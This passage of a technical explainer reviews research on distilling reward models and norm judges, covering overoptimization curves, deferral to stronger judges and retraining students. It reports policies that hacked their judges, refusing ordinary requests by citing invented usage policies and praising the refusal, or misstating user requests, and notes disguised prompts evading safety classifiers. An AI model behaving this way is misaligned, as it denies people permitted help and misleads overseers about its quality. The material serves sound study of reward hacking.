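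Errors draw the policy toward an action only when they are lenient, and the student's imitation errors can cancel the teacher's mistakes. If the student were too strict about asking and scored it 0.9, its error would offset most of the teacher's mistake, and the robot would be better off with the student than with the teacher. But training favors the action with the most lenient combined error, and among thousands of possible actions that error can be large even when the average error is tiny.

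### The overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of imitation error alone. They used one reward model with 6 billion parameters as both the teacher and the gold judge, so the inherited error was zero. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of chatbot responses, then trained students with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those comparisons. Finally, they trained a policy on each student's score while the gold judge graded the results.

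The student's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d), where d = √KL

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, so d measures how far training has moved the policy. R is the gain in gold score, in units of that score's normal spread. Dividing both sides by d gives the average gain per unit of distance, which is α at d = 1 and drops by β every time d grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The formula fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.

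Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

d* = exp( α/β − 1 ), with a gain of β · d*

The gain returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e times the distance at which it peaks. Beyond that point the policy is worse than when it started.

Gao and colleagues found that they could use the same α for students of every size, while β shrank steadily as the student grew. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.36. For a larger student with β = 0.4, the peak moves to d = 4.5 and the gain rises to 1.79. The policy can train longer against the larger student and reach a higher gold score, but that score also falls eventually.

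They attribute the downturn mostly to staleness. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the student's training data, the student may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. A penalty on the KL divergence acted like stopping the run early and didn't improve the best trade-off between distance and gold score.

More labels helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, students of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score.

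Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, KL ) )

where M is the number of labelled comparisons. A policy that moves much further than log M from its starting point has used up what the labels can tell it, and going on risks overoptimization. On this formula, increasing the labels from 20,000 to 200,000 raises the ceiling by only 11%.

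Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by having a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 pairs and training students with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold scores, and it still fitted well when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest student, plain log M fitted about equally well. These experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy instead of training one, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same improvement. A team therefore can't use the formula to decide when to stop a training run. The formula suggests, however, that adding more labels of the same kind is a slow way to make a student safe to optimize against.

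### Students that reason and students that don't

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Yixin Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (March 2026), repeats this design with much stronger models. It comes closest to addressing whether a policy can exploit a distilled judge, although it concerns the general quality of chatbot answers rather than norms.

The teacher and gold judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which reasons in writing before it answers. It read a user's instruction and a response, and gave the response a whole-number score from 0 to 9. Its prompt put following the instruction first, then helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, and required very low scores for responses written to manipulate the judge. Liu and colleagues added that rule because policies in their preliminary runs had produced such responses.

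About 164,000 scored responses made up the training data. The students were Qwen3 models in two versions:

- Non-reasoning students, with 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score and nothing else.
- Reasoning students, with 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters, first learned to reproduce the teacher's written reasoning along with its score. They then went through reinforcement learning, where the reward was 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81 for a predicted score ŝ and a teacher's score s, and −1 for an invalid score.

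The second stage mainly fixed formatting. Before it, 5% to 10% of the reasoning students' outputs ran on without stopping or were otherwise malformed, and afterwards less than 1% were.

The chatbots Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B served as policies. Each trained for up to 1,200 steps on instructions the students had not seen. The reward was a probability-weighted average score, as in Lee and colleagues' direct scoring. The gold judge then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out instructions.

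### Close agreement, opposite outcomes

Before training any policy, Liu and colleagues measured the students' agreement with the gold judge on 738 responses using Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The 14B non-reasoning student scored 87.8 and the 8B reasoning student 89.3. Based on these scores, a team might well choose whichever was cheaper to run.

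During training, almost every policy eventually got close to the maximum score of 9 from the student it was trained on, but the gold judge's scores differed depending on the student. Every policy trained on a non-reasoning student ended in severe reward hacking, with its gold score falling as the student's score rose. Larger non-reasoning students delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, as the shrinking β in Gao and colleagues' curve would predict, but none prevented it. The gold scores of policies trained on the 4B and 8B reasoning students kept rising and ended very high.

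The table includes several variants that Liu and colleagues trained to find the cause.

| Student | Agreement with gold judge | Policies under the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning (982 tokens on average) | 89.3 | High scores |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, shorter reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | In between |
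| 8B, very short reasoning (43 tokens) | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning not copied from the teacher | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning not copied from the teacher | 85.1 | Reward hacking |

Ranking these students by agreement doesn't show which ones are better to train a policy against. The student with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while the 4B reasoning student had lower agreement than either 14B student but produced policies with high gold scores. This is probably because all 738 test responses came from ordinary chatbots. None came from a policy trained for a thousand steps to produce responses the student overrates, so the test couldn't measure the errors that such a policy exploits.

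Lyu and colleagues found the same weakness in accuracy scores for judges of mathematics. They used each judge's accuracy on ordinary answers to predict which tricks a policy would exploit, assuming that less accurate judges are easier to fool. The prediction had an area under the curve of 0.379, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Four judges are too few to show that accuracy makes a judge easier to fool, but accuracy clearly didn't protect these judges.

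### Policies that please the teacher by refusing

The gold scores of the policies trained on reasoning students rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Liu and colleagues read the answers of the Llama policy trained on the 4B reasoning student and found that it refused ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits. It claimed that each request broke a usage policy, which it invented to fit the request, and then added text that praised the refusal as correct. It did this consistently across more than 100 answers they inspected.

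The gold judge gave these refusals high scores. In one verdict quoted in the paper, it treats the invented policy as real, concludes that refusing was right, and awards a 9. Liu and colleagues rewrote the judge's prompt several times, eventually adding rules aimed at this pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The non-reasoning students had a large imitation error on the answers their policies learned to write, since student and teacher scored them differently. For the refusals, the imitation error was small and the inherited error was close to its maximum. The teacher's scores could reveal the imitation error, but somebody had to read the answers to find the inherited error.

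The exploit also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative-writing half of Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model. The Llama policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts, and the other two policies scored lower overall. Both judges are models from 2025, and a current frontier model might not be fooled by the refusals.

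Liu and colleagues also trained students to pick the better of two answers. The reasoning student agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% of pairs and the non-reasoning student on 90.0%, and the outcomes differed in the same way. The policy trained on the reasoning student found a different exploit, misstating the user's request so that its own answer seemed to fit best. This policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, about the same as OpenAI's o3.

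### What made the difference

Reasoning in writing did not by itself make a student faithful. Liu and colleagues skipped the stage in which students copy the teacher's reasoning and trained the 4B and 8B students by reinforcement learning alone. These students still reasoned before scoring, but the policies trained against them hacked them much as policies had hacked the non-reasoning students. For the 4B student, including the copying stage raised agreement only from 85.1 to 85.9, but it reversed the outcome.

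Giving the student rubrics from the gold judge didn't replace the judge's reasoning either. The gold judge wrote a rubric, a list of points to check, for every instruction, and the 14B non-reasoning student received these rubrics both while learning to score and while supplying the reward. The rubrics raised an untrained 14B model's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but they added two points for the trained student and didn't stop the reward hacking.

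Policies were better on average when the student judge reasoned for longer. Liu and colleagues had the gold judge reason at low, medium or high effort and trained an 8B student on each version. The students averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens per verdict. Policies trained against the 43-token student reached high student scores soonest and hacked the student most severely. The 200-token student produced better policies, especially from Qwen2.5, though on average they fell short of those trained against the 982-token student. The 43-token student's weaker results may be partly due to its training data, because the researchers kept only the cases where low-effort reasoning reached the same score as high-effort reasoning. That left 125,000 examples instead of 164,000 and probably removed many of the difficult ones.

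The student's size still mattered. Policies trained against the 1.7B reasoning student reached higher peak gold scores than those trained against its non-reasoning counterpart and hacked their judge less severely, but their gold scores eventually fell.

A KL penalty didn't prevent reward hacking. Liu and colleagues tried four weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with the 14B non-reasoning student and the Llama policy, and the hacking was similar in every run. As Gao and colleagues had found, the penalty discourages moving away from the starting policy whether the move is good or bad.

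### Why a better student leads to the teacher's weaknesses

The simplest explanation is the one in the three-action example. A crude student has weaknesses of its own that are easy to find, and once a policy exploits one, its scores are near the maximum and further training changes it little. A faithful student has fewer of these, so training keeps changing the policy until it exploits a weakness that the student shares with its teacher. The long, slow period before the gold scores rose sharply fits this explanation.

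Lyu and colleagues observed a similar succession in mathematics. They planted 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a bare claim to be correct, in a policy's early training data and recorded which kind the policy exploited first against each judge. They then repeated two of the runs with a rule that rejected that kind of answer. In both, the policy came to exploit a different kind, only 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 in the other.

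It is less clear how the student acquired the shared weakness. It may have learned it from the teacher's reasoning, which would explain why students trained without that reasoning led to policies that the gold judge scored poorly. But GPT-4.1 was also fooled by the refusals, and no student in the study had learned from it. Many language models may tend to accept confident statements about what the rules are, in which case changing the teacher wouldn't remove the weakness. Training the same student on the reasoning of a teacher that rejects these refusals would help distinguish the two explanations.

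The advantage of written reasoning may also be specific to open-ended judgments. In mathematics, Huang and colleagues found almost the reverse. Judges that wrote out their reasoning accepted worthless answers such as gibberish at high rates, while judges trained to give only a verdict rarely did. When a policy was trained against a verdict-only judge with 3 billion parameters, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a manipulative answer more opportunities to mislead the judge.

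This is probably because the judges had different tasks. Huang and colleagues' judges were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it, which a small network can do without reasoning first. Liu and colleagues' judges had no reference and had to work out what a good answer would be. Most norm judgments are of the second kind. Where a norm only requires matching, such as checking a room against a list of private rooms, a small verdict-only classifier takes less compute and may also be more robust.

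### The price of a faithful student

The students that held up best took a lot of compute to run. Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to host the reasoning student. A full run took around 120 hours, so scoring alone used about 3,840 GPU-hours. Training a reasoning student took roughly another 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, most of it in the reinforcement learning stage, which mainly fixed formatting. Training a non-reasoning student took 80 to 160 GPU-hours.

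At a guessed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, hosting the student costs about $7,700 per policy. The paper gives a batch size of 1,024 with eight responses per instruction. If the batch size counts instructions, the student scored about 9.8 million responses at $0.0008 each. If it counts responses, the student scored 1.2 million at $0.006 each. The earlier break-even table assumed $0.000001 per student score and $0.0001 for a short verdict from Claude Haiku 5.5. Long chatbot responses would raise the price of a Haiku verdict, but a student that writes nearly a thousand tokens per verdict can evidently cost as much as calling a commercial model.

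Comparing responses in pairs would make this worse, because eight responses require 28 comparisons instead of eight scores. Liu and colleagues found that training took about six times as long on the same hardware.

The students in the earlier parts of the household example, and all those in NetHack, were small networks that output a number. They correspond to Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning students but are ten to several thousand times smaller. The savings calculated for them are real but apply to the type of student that every policy in this study learned to exploit.

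### The run that nobody did

Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy directly on gpt-oss-120b, so their results can't show whether distillation made exploitation worse overall. For the non-reasoning students it very likely did, by the gold judge's standard, because the policies trained against them settled on answers that the teacher scored poorly. For the reasoning students it's unclear. The teacher gives the refusals close to full marks, so a policy trained directly on it would also be rewarded for producing them, but it might find that exploit sooner, later or not at all.

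In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B, one of Liu and colleagues' three policies, directly against gpt-oss-120b. The judge checked each answer to a medical or scientific question against a list of criteria written for that question, and a panel of three frontier models rechecked its verdicts. Of the criteria the judge newly credited at each checkpoint, the panel unanimously rejected between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. So a policy trained directly on this teacher need not collapse, at least when the teacher answers narrow questions instead of giving one overall score. But when frontier models compared answers without the criteria, they preferred the policy's answers from before training. The trained policy covered more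 of the listed points but was less accurate and less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the criteria, which would affect even a perfect judge.

Some of these exploits would be harder to carry out against a norm critic. The household robot's reward has a separate task term, so a robot that refuses to fetch the medicine by citing an imaginary privacy rule doesn't earn the 1 point for delivery. In Liu and colleagues' setup, one score covered everything, so the policy lost no reward for a refusal that the judge approved of. An agent that talks or reports on its own actions would have more opportunities to use these exploits.

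A team can measure the two errors separately during training by adding human verdicts to the staleness check described earlier, in which the teacher rescores a sample of the policy's recent actions. The team can estimate the imitation error by subtracting the teacher's average score from the student's, and the inherited error by subtracting the human average from the teacher's. For 300 actions, the teacher's verdicts would cost $1.20 at the earlier price for Claude Opus 5.5, and human verdicts would cost about $200 at Lee and colleagues' $0.67 per label. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, comparing the student with the teacher would have caught the policies trained on non-reasoning students, but only the human verdicts would have caught the refusals.

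## Asking the large model only about doubtful cases, and refreshing the small one

Comparing the student with the teacher on a sample of recent actions can reveal that the student is failing, but it doesn't repair the reward. A team can repair it by keeping the teacher in use during training, either to judge doubtful cases (deferral) or to relabel the current policy's behavior for retraining the student (refreshing). *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate screen interfaces, reports a trend toward mixed designs, in which rewards combine several sources such as written rules, language-model judges and learned models.

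### How a fast model measures its own doubt

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot using a fast reward model that deferred uncertain cases to a stronger judge. The fast model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 6,766 human comparisons, so it isn't distilled from a larger model. The judge is DeepSeek-R1, a large open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

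The fast model compares two responses instead of scoring one. Only differences between Bradley-Terry scores matter, so two equally good models can give the same response different scores, and a spread of scores needn't indicate doubt. Comparisons and yes-or-no verdicts both avoid this problem, so the method should also work for a norm student.

1. The network turns the prompt and both responses into a list of numbers, h. A constraint on its weights helps to keep unlike inputs apart.
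2. A layer with fixed random weights converts h into 4,096 features, φ. A weighted sum of the features, g, estimates how much better the first response is.
3. After training, one more pass over the training pairs builds a matrix Σ, which records the combinations of features that the data covered. For a new pair,

uncertainty = √( 1 + 10 · φᵀΣφ )

This is close to 1 for pairs that resemble the training data and larger for unfamiliar ones.

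4. The fast model's score is g divided by the uncertainty.
5. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the program asks the judge instead. The judge picks a response or declares a tie, and the program records 2, −2 or 0.

Suppose g is 1.5. For a familiar pair with an uncertainty of 1, the probability that the first response is better is σ(1.5) = 0.82. With an uncertainty of 1.4, the probability drops to 0.74, and the pair would go to the judge if the uncertainty threshold were 1.35.

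The rule ignores how close g is to zero. Xu and colleagues reason that people will disagree about some pairs however much data the model has seen, and that a stronger judge adds little on those pairs. At the norm boundary, a teacher can help when an unfamiliar detail changes the verdict, such as a sleeper having asked to be woken, but it can't settle a case on which competent judges disagree.

### How both kinds of verdict enter the update

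For each prompt, the policy writes four responses, which make six pairs. The advantage of response i, which sets how strongly training encourages it, is

A(i) = ⅓ · Σ d(i, j), over the three other responses j

where d(i, j) is the fast model's score for the pair or, if the program deferred, the judge's 2, 0 or −2. Suppose the fast model gives a response 0.6, −0.3 and −0.4 against the other three. Its advantage is −0.03, so training barely changes it. If the last pair is unfamiliar and the judge prefers this response, the advantage becomes (0.6 − 0.3 + 2) / 3 = 0.77. One deferred comparison can therefore outweigh the rest.

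### Accuracy at each share of judge calls

Xu and colleagues first tested the routing on two sets of response pairs with known answers: RewardBench, with 2,985 pairs, and RM-Bench, with 11,943, many of which have a misleading style. As a control, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

| Test | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs |
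|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
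| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, judging 42.5% of the pairs captured 86% of the improvement available from judging them all. On RM-Bench, 44.1% captured 69%.

Uncertain pairs also take the judge longer. Judging 24.1% of RewardBench took 540 seconds when the pairs were uncertain and 361 seconds when they were random. Deferral still scored higher for the same judge time, since random routing covered 42.5% of the pairs in 541 seconds but scored only 89.1%.

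Results are mixed on the safety questions, which are the closest to norms. On RewardBench's safety pairs, the fast model scored 89.4% and the judge 91.1%. Deferring 42.5% of all pairs to the judge gave 90.0% on the safety pairs, while random routing gave 91.6%. On RM-Bench's safety pairs, deferral did better than random routing (92.7% against 91.6%). The judge was less than two points better than the fast model on either set, so no routing rule could have raised the score much. A team distilling norm judgments should measure the gap between the two models on borderline cases before building a router.

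Xu and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 19,500 prompts. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both measure how often a judge prefers the policy's answers to a baseline model's, and the AlpacaEval figures here are corrected for length. MT-Bench scores answers out of 10. In cells with two figures, the first is for deferral and the second for random routing.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
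|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5% | 22.31% | 7.47 |
| None | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| About 6.5% | 28.9% / 26.5% | 26.28% / 25.70% | 7.65 / 7.71 |
| About 9% | 28.9% / 27.7% | 26.34% / 25.14% | 7.63 / 7.41 |
| About 18% | 29.8% / 28.5% | 26.45% / 25.98% | 7.71 / 7.45 |

Deferral beat random routing in eight of the nine comparisons, but the margins are small. On Arena-Hard, each score is uncertain by about two points either way, and most of the improvement came from the fast model alone. No run used the judge for every pair, so it is unknown how high the scores would be if one did. Final scores can't show whether a policy had begun to exploit its reward.

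A team can discard doubtful scores instead of sending them to a judge. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, train three reward models and treat disagreement among them as a sign that none can be trusted. They discard or penalize cases with high uncertainty, and report better chatbots than when they used every score. This method doesn't need a judge, but it works less well for norms. If the program drops a doubtful penalty and keeps the task reward, every doubtful action goes unpenalized. If it penalizes doubt, the household robot will avoid any room it hasn't seen before.

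### What a deferral band costs

A simpler rule sends the large model every case whose score is close to the decision threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues use this rule in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their small classifier uses numbers Gemini has already computed while processing the request, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a separate language-model judge. They trained it on labelled prompts rather than on the large model's verdicts.

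With a threshold t and a half-width δ, the program defers whenever the score s satisfies

t − δ ≤ s ≤ t + δ

Setting δ to zero turns off deferral, and a very large δ sends every case to the large model. Kramár and colleagues also let the two edges of the band move separately, which helps when missed violations and false alarms are not equally harmful.

If u is the price of a small-model score, c the price of a large-model verdict and f the share of cases deferred, the average cost per case is

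C = u + f · c

The paper's best combination with Gemini 2.5 Flash sends 8% of prompts to Flash. With f = 8% and u = 0.0001c, C is 0.0801c, or about a twelfth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The paper reports roughly a fiftieth. An appendix gives the share as about 3%, which would make the cost about a thirty-third. Some test prompts ran to a million tokens, so the reported cost may be lower because the deferred prompts were shorter and cheaper than average.

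For the household robot's 10 million steps, deferring 8% to Claude Opus 5.5 at $0.004 a verdict would cost $3,200, compared with $40,000 for scoring every step directly. Claude Haiku 5.5 could judge every step for $1,000, so deferral makes sense here only if the stronger model's verdicts on doubtful cases are worth the extra $2,200. The cost rises to $16,000 if the policy drifts during training toward borderline behavior and 40% of its steps fall inside the band. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold to keep the number of calls within a limit, but the student then has to judge more of the doubtful cases as they become more common.

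Kramár and colleagues combine missed attacks and false alarms into one weighted error rate, which was 2.64% for the small classifier and 2.04% for Flash. Sending a random 8% of cases to Flash would give about 2.59%, but sending the doubtful ones brought the error below Flash's own. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the ranking could be wrong.

Deferring past the best point increased the error. To see how this can happen, take a hypothetical small model that is confident about 900 of 1,000 cases and gets 1% of them wrong, while the large model gets 2% of them wrong. On the 100 doubtful cases, the small model gets 20% wrong and the large one 5%. The small model alone makes 29 mistakes and the large one 23. Deferring only the doubtful cases reduces the total to 9 + 5 = 14. Each further deferral raises the chance of a wrong verdict on that case from 1% to 2%.

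This depends on the small model being better than the large one on some cases. A small model trained only on the large model's verdicts seldom will be, although averaging out the large model's random errors can help. For most distilled norm models, the reason to stop deferring to the large model would be the cost of querying it.

### A fast screen in front of a model that reads the rules

OpenAI uses a one-sided version of the same idea. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that take a written policy and a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies, and output a verdict. As with the prompted critics described earlier, a developer can change the policy by editing its text, without retraining a classifier. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces a set of ready-made policies written as prompts for these models.

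The company uses a similar model internally, called Safety Reasoner. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers tuned for high recall pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews it. Even with this filtering, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some launches.

A screen like this would help with the false alarms that made the robot's corridor route score worse than the bedroom route. Suppose the screen has the error rates of the trespassing classifier from the text games, and a flag triggers a teacher call instead of a penalty. If the teacher clears every false alarm, the corridor route gets no penalty, while the bedroom route still incurs 0.29 in penalties to save 0.25 in time, so the robot takes the corridor. With flags on about 6.5% of acceptable actions, 10 million steps would require about 650,000 calls, or $2,600 on Opus 5.5. The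 screen would still miss 3.4% of violations, and these would never reach the teacher.

The large model isn't always a better judge than the small one. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the 120b model was right under every policy in 46.3% of cases, the 20b model in 43.6%, and Safety Reasoner in 52.2%. This measure is strict, since with five policies and independent errors, 46.3% would mean being right about 86% of the time on each. Still, the findings suggest that a written rule is most useful when the norm has just changed or good labels are scarce. A student distilled from a model like gpt-oss-safeguard wouldn't get the advantage of high-quality labels, because it would be trained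 on that model's own verdicts.

### Retraining on the current policy's behavior

Deferral corrects individual rewards but leaves the student unchanged. Xu and colleagues mention feeding the judged pairs back into the student as an extension they didn't try. ONI, the NetHack system, labels new events continuously, while other systems refresh the student in rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured the effect of such rounds on exploitation. The policy was a chatbot with 410 million parameters, and the students had 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels and served as the gold judge. Each of the four rounds had the same steps:

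1. The latest policy writes pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions.
2. The large reward model picks the better response in each pair.
3. A new student trains on the labels.
4. A policy trains against the new student for 6,000 steps.

In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original chatbot no longer collapsed this way. Improvement slowed after the third round, and slight overoptimization remained.

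Keeping the labels from all rounds worked best, partly because it provided four times as much data. But students trained on only the latest 1,000 labels also avoided the collapse with no more data than the first student had, so fresh labels helped even without a larger dataset. A norm team has another reason to keep the old labels. Once the robot stops crossing the bedroom, its recent behavior contains no crossings, and a student retrained on that behavior alone might no longer recognize one as a breach.

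Refreshing the student didn't reliably repair a policy that had already overoptimized. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Blending the old and new policies worked better, but it couldn't recover the worst runs. If a robot has learned to exploit the student, its team may have to go back to an earlier version of the robot as well as retrain the student.

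Some web agents also learn from a judge trained on agents' own attempts. To cut the cost of judging, *OpenWebRL* (2026) distills GPT-4.1's verdicts on 12,500 attempts, gathered while agents worked online, into an 8-billion-parameter judge.

*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) generates new tasks as training proceeds. In each phase, a language model writes variations on the instructions that the agent failed to complete. A network that predicts success then selects those of medium difficulty, and a trained model judges whether each attempt succeeded. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B's success rate on 165 web tasks rose from 4.8% to 42.4%. A team working on norms could have a language model write variations on each violation found, and have the teacher label them before the robot tries them. New tasks also include situations that the student hasn't seen, which increases the need for fresh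 labels.

### What each remedy leaves behind

The earlier example with the lights off shows where the remedies differ. The next table uses invented verdicts to compare the robot's reward for three ways of crossing the bedroom, relative to taking the corridor. The correct verdict is 1 in every row, which would make each crossing worth −0.05. Deferral applies when the student's verdict is between 0.3 and 0.7, and refreshing is assumed to make the student match the teacher.

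| How the robot crosses | Student's verdict | Teacher's verdict | Reward, student alone | Reward, with deferral | Reward, after refreshing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the sleeper dozes | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| With the lights off | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| After asking and getting no answer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Deferring doubtful cases to the teacher removes the reward for crossing past a dozing sleeper, because the student's confidence is low there. It doesn't change the reward for crossing in the dark, which the student misjudges with high confidence. Refreshing the student removes the imitation error in both cases. Neither method changes the reward for asking and then going in anyway, because the teacher's judgment is also wrong in that case.

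Training tends to push a policy toward violations that the student confidently misses. If the penalty is proportional to the student's probability of a breach, a violation is penalized least when that probability is near zero, well outside the band of cases sent to the large model. Deferral adds to this pressure because it corrects the doubtful violations, so only those the student confidently misses still increase the policy's reward.

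Neither Xu and colleagues nor Wolf and colleagues tested whether policies learn to do this, but the experiment with reasoning and non-reasoning students offers indirect evidence. In that experiment, non-reasoning students gave scores close to the maximum of 9 to policies' answers that the teacher scored poorly. The reward was a probability-weighted average, so an average of 8.9 requires the student to put at least 90% of its probability on a 9. The students were wrong with almost no uncertainty, so a rule that defers answers with middling scores would have deferred few of these.

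Measuring unfamiliarity, as Xu and colleagues do, might catch more of them, since a student can give a confident verdict on an answer unlike anything in its training data. It would still miss a violation that resembles the training data. Disguised requests can also get past the large model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote cyberattack requests as stories, the share missed by Kramár and colleagues' small classifier rose from 8.6% to 42.5%, and the share missed by Flash rose from 8.6% to 20.7%. The test didn't involve training a policy against either classifier, and the error rates don't show how many of the small classifier's misses fell inside the band.

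Combining the remedies carelessly can preserve the student's confident mistakes. If a team retrains the student only on the cases it deferred, the new labels will include the dozing sleeper but no dark crossings. Sending the teacher a random 1% of all steps, whatever the student's confidence, would avoid this. Over 10 million steps, that is 100,000 verdicts, or $400 on Opus 5.5. If one step in a thousand is a dark crossing, the sample would contain about 100 of them, which should be enough to notice the pattern and start correcting it.
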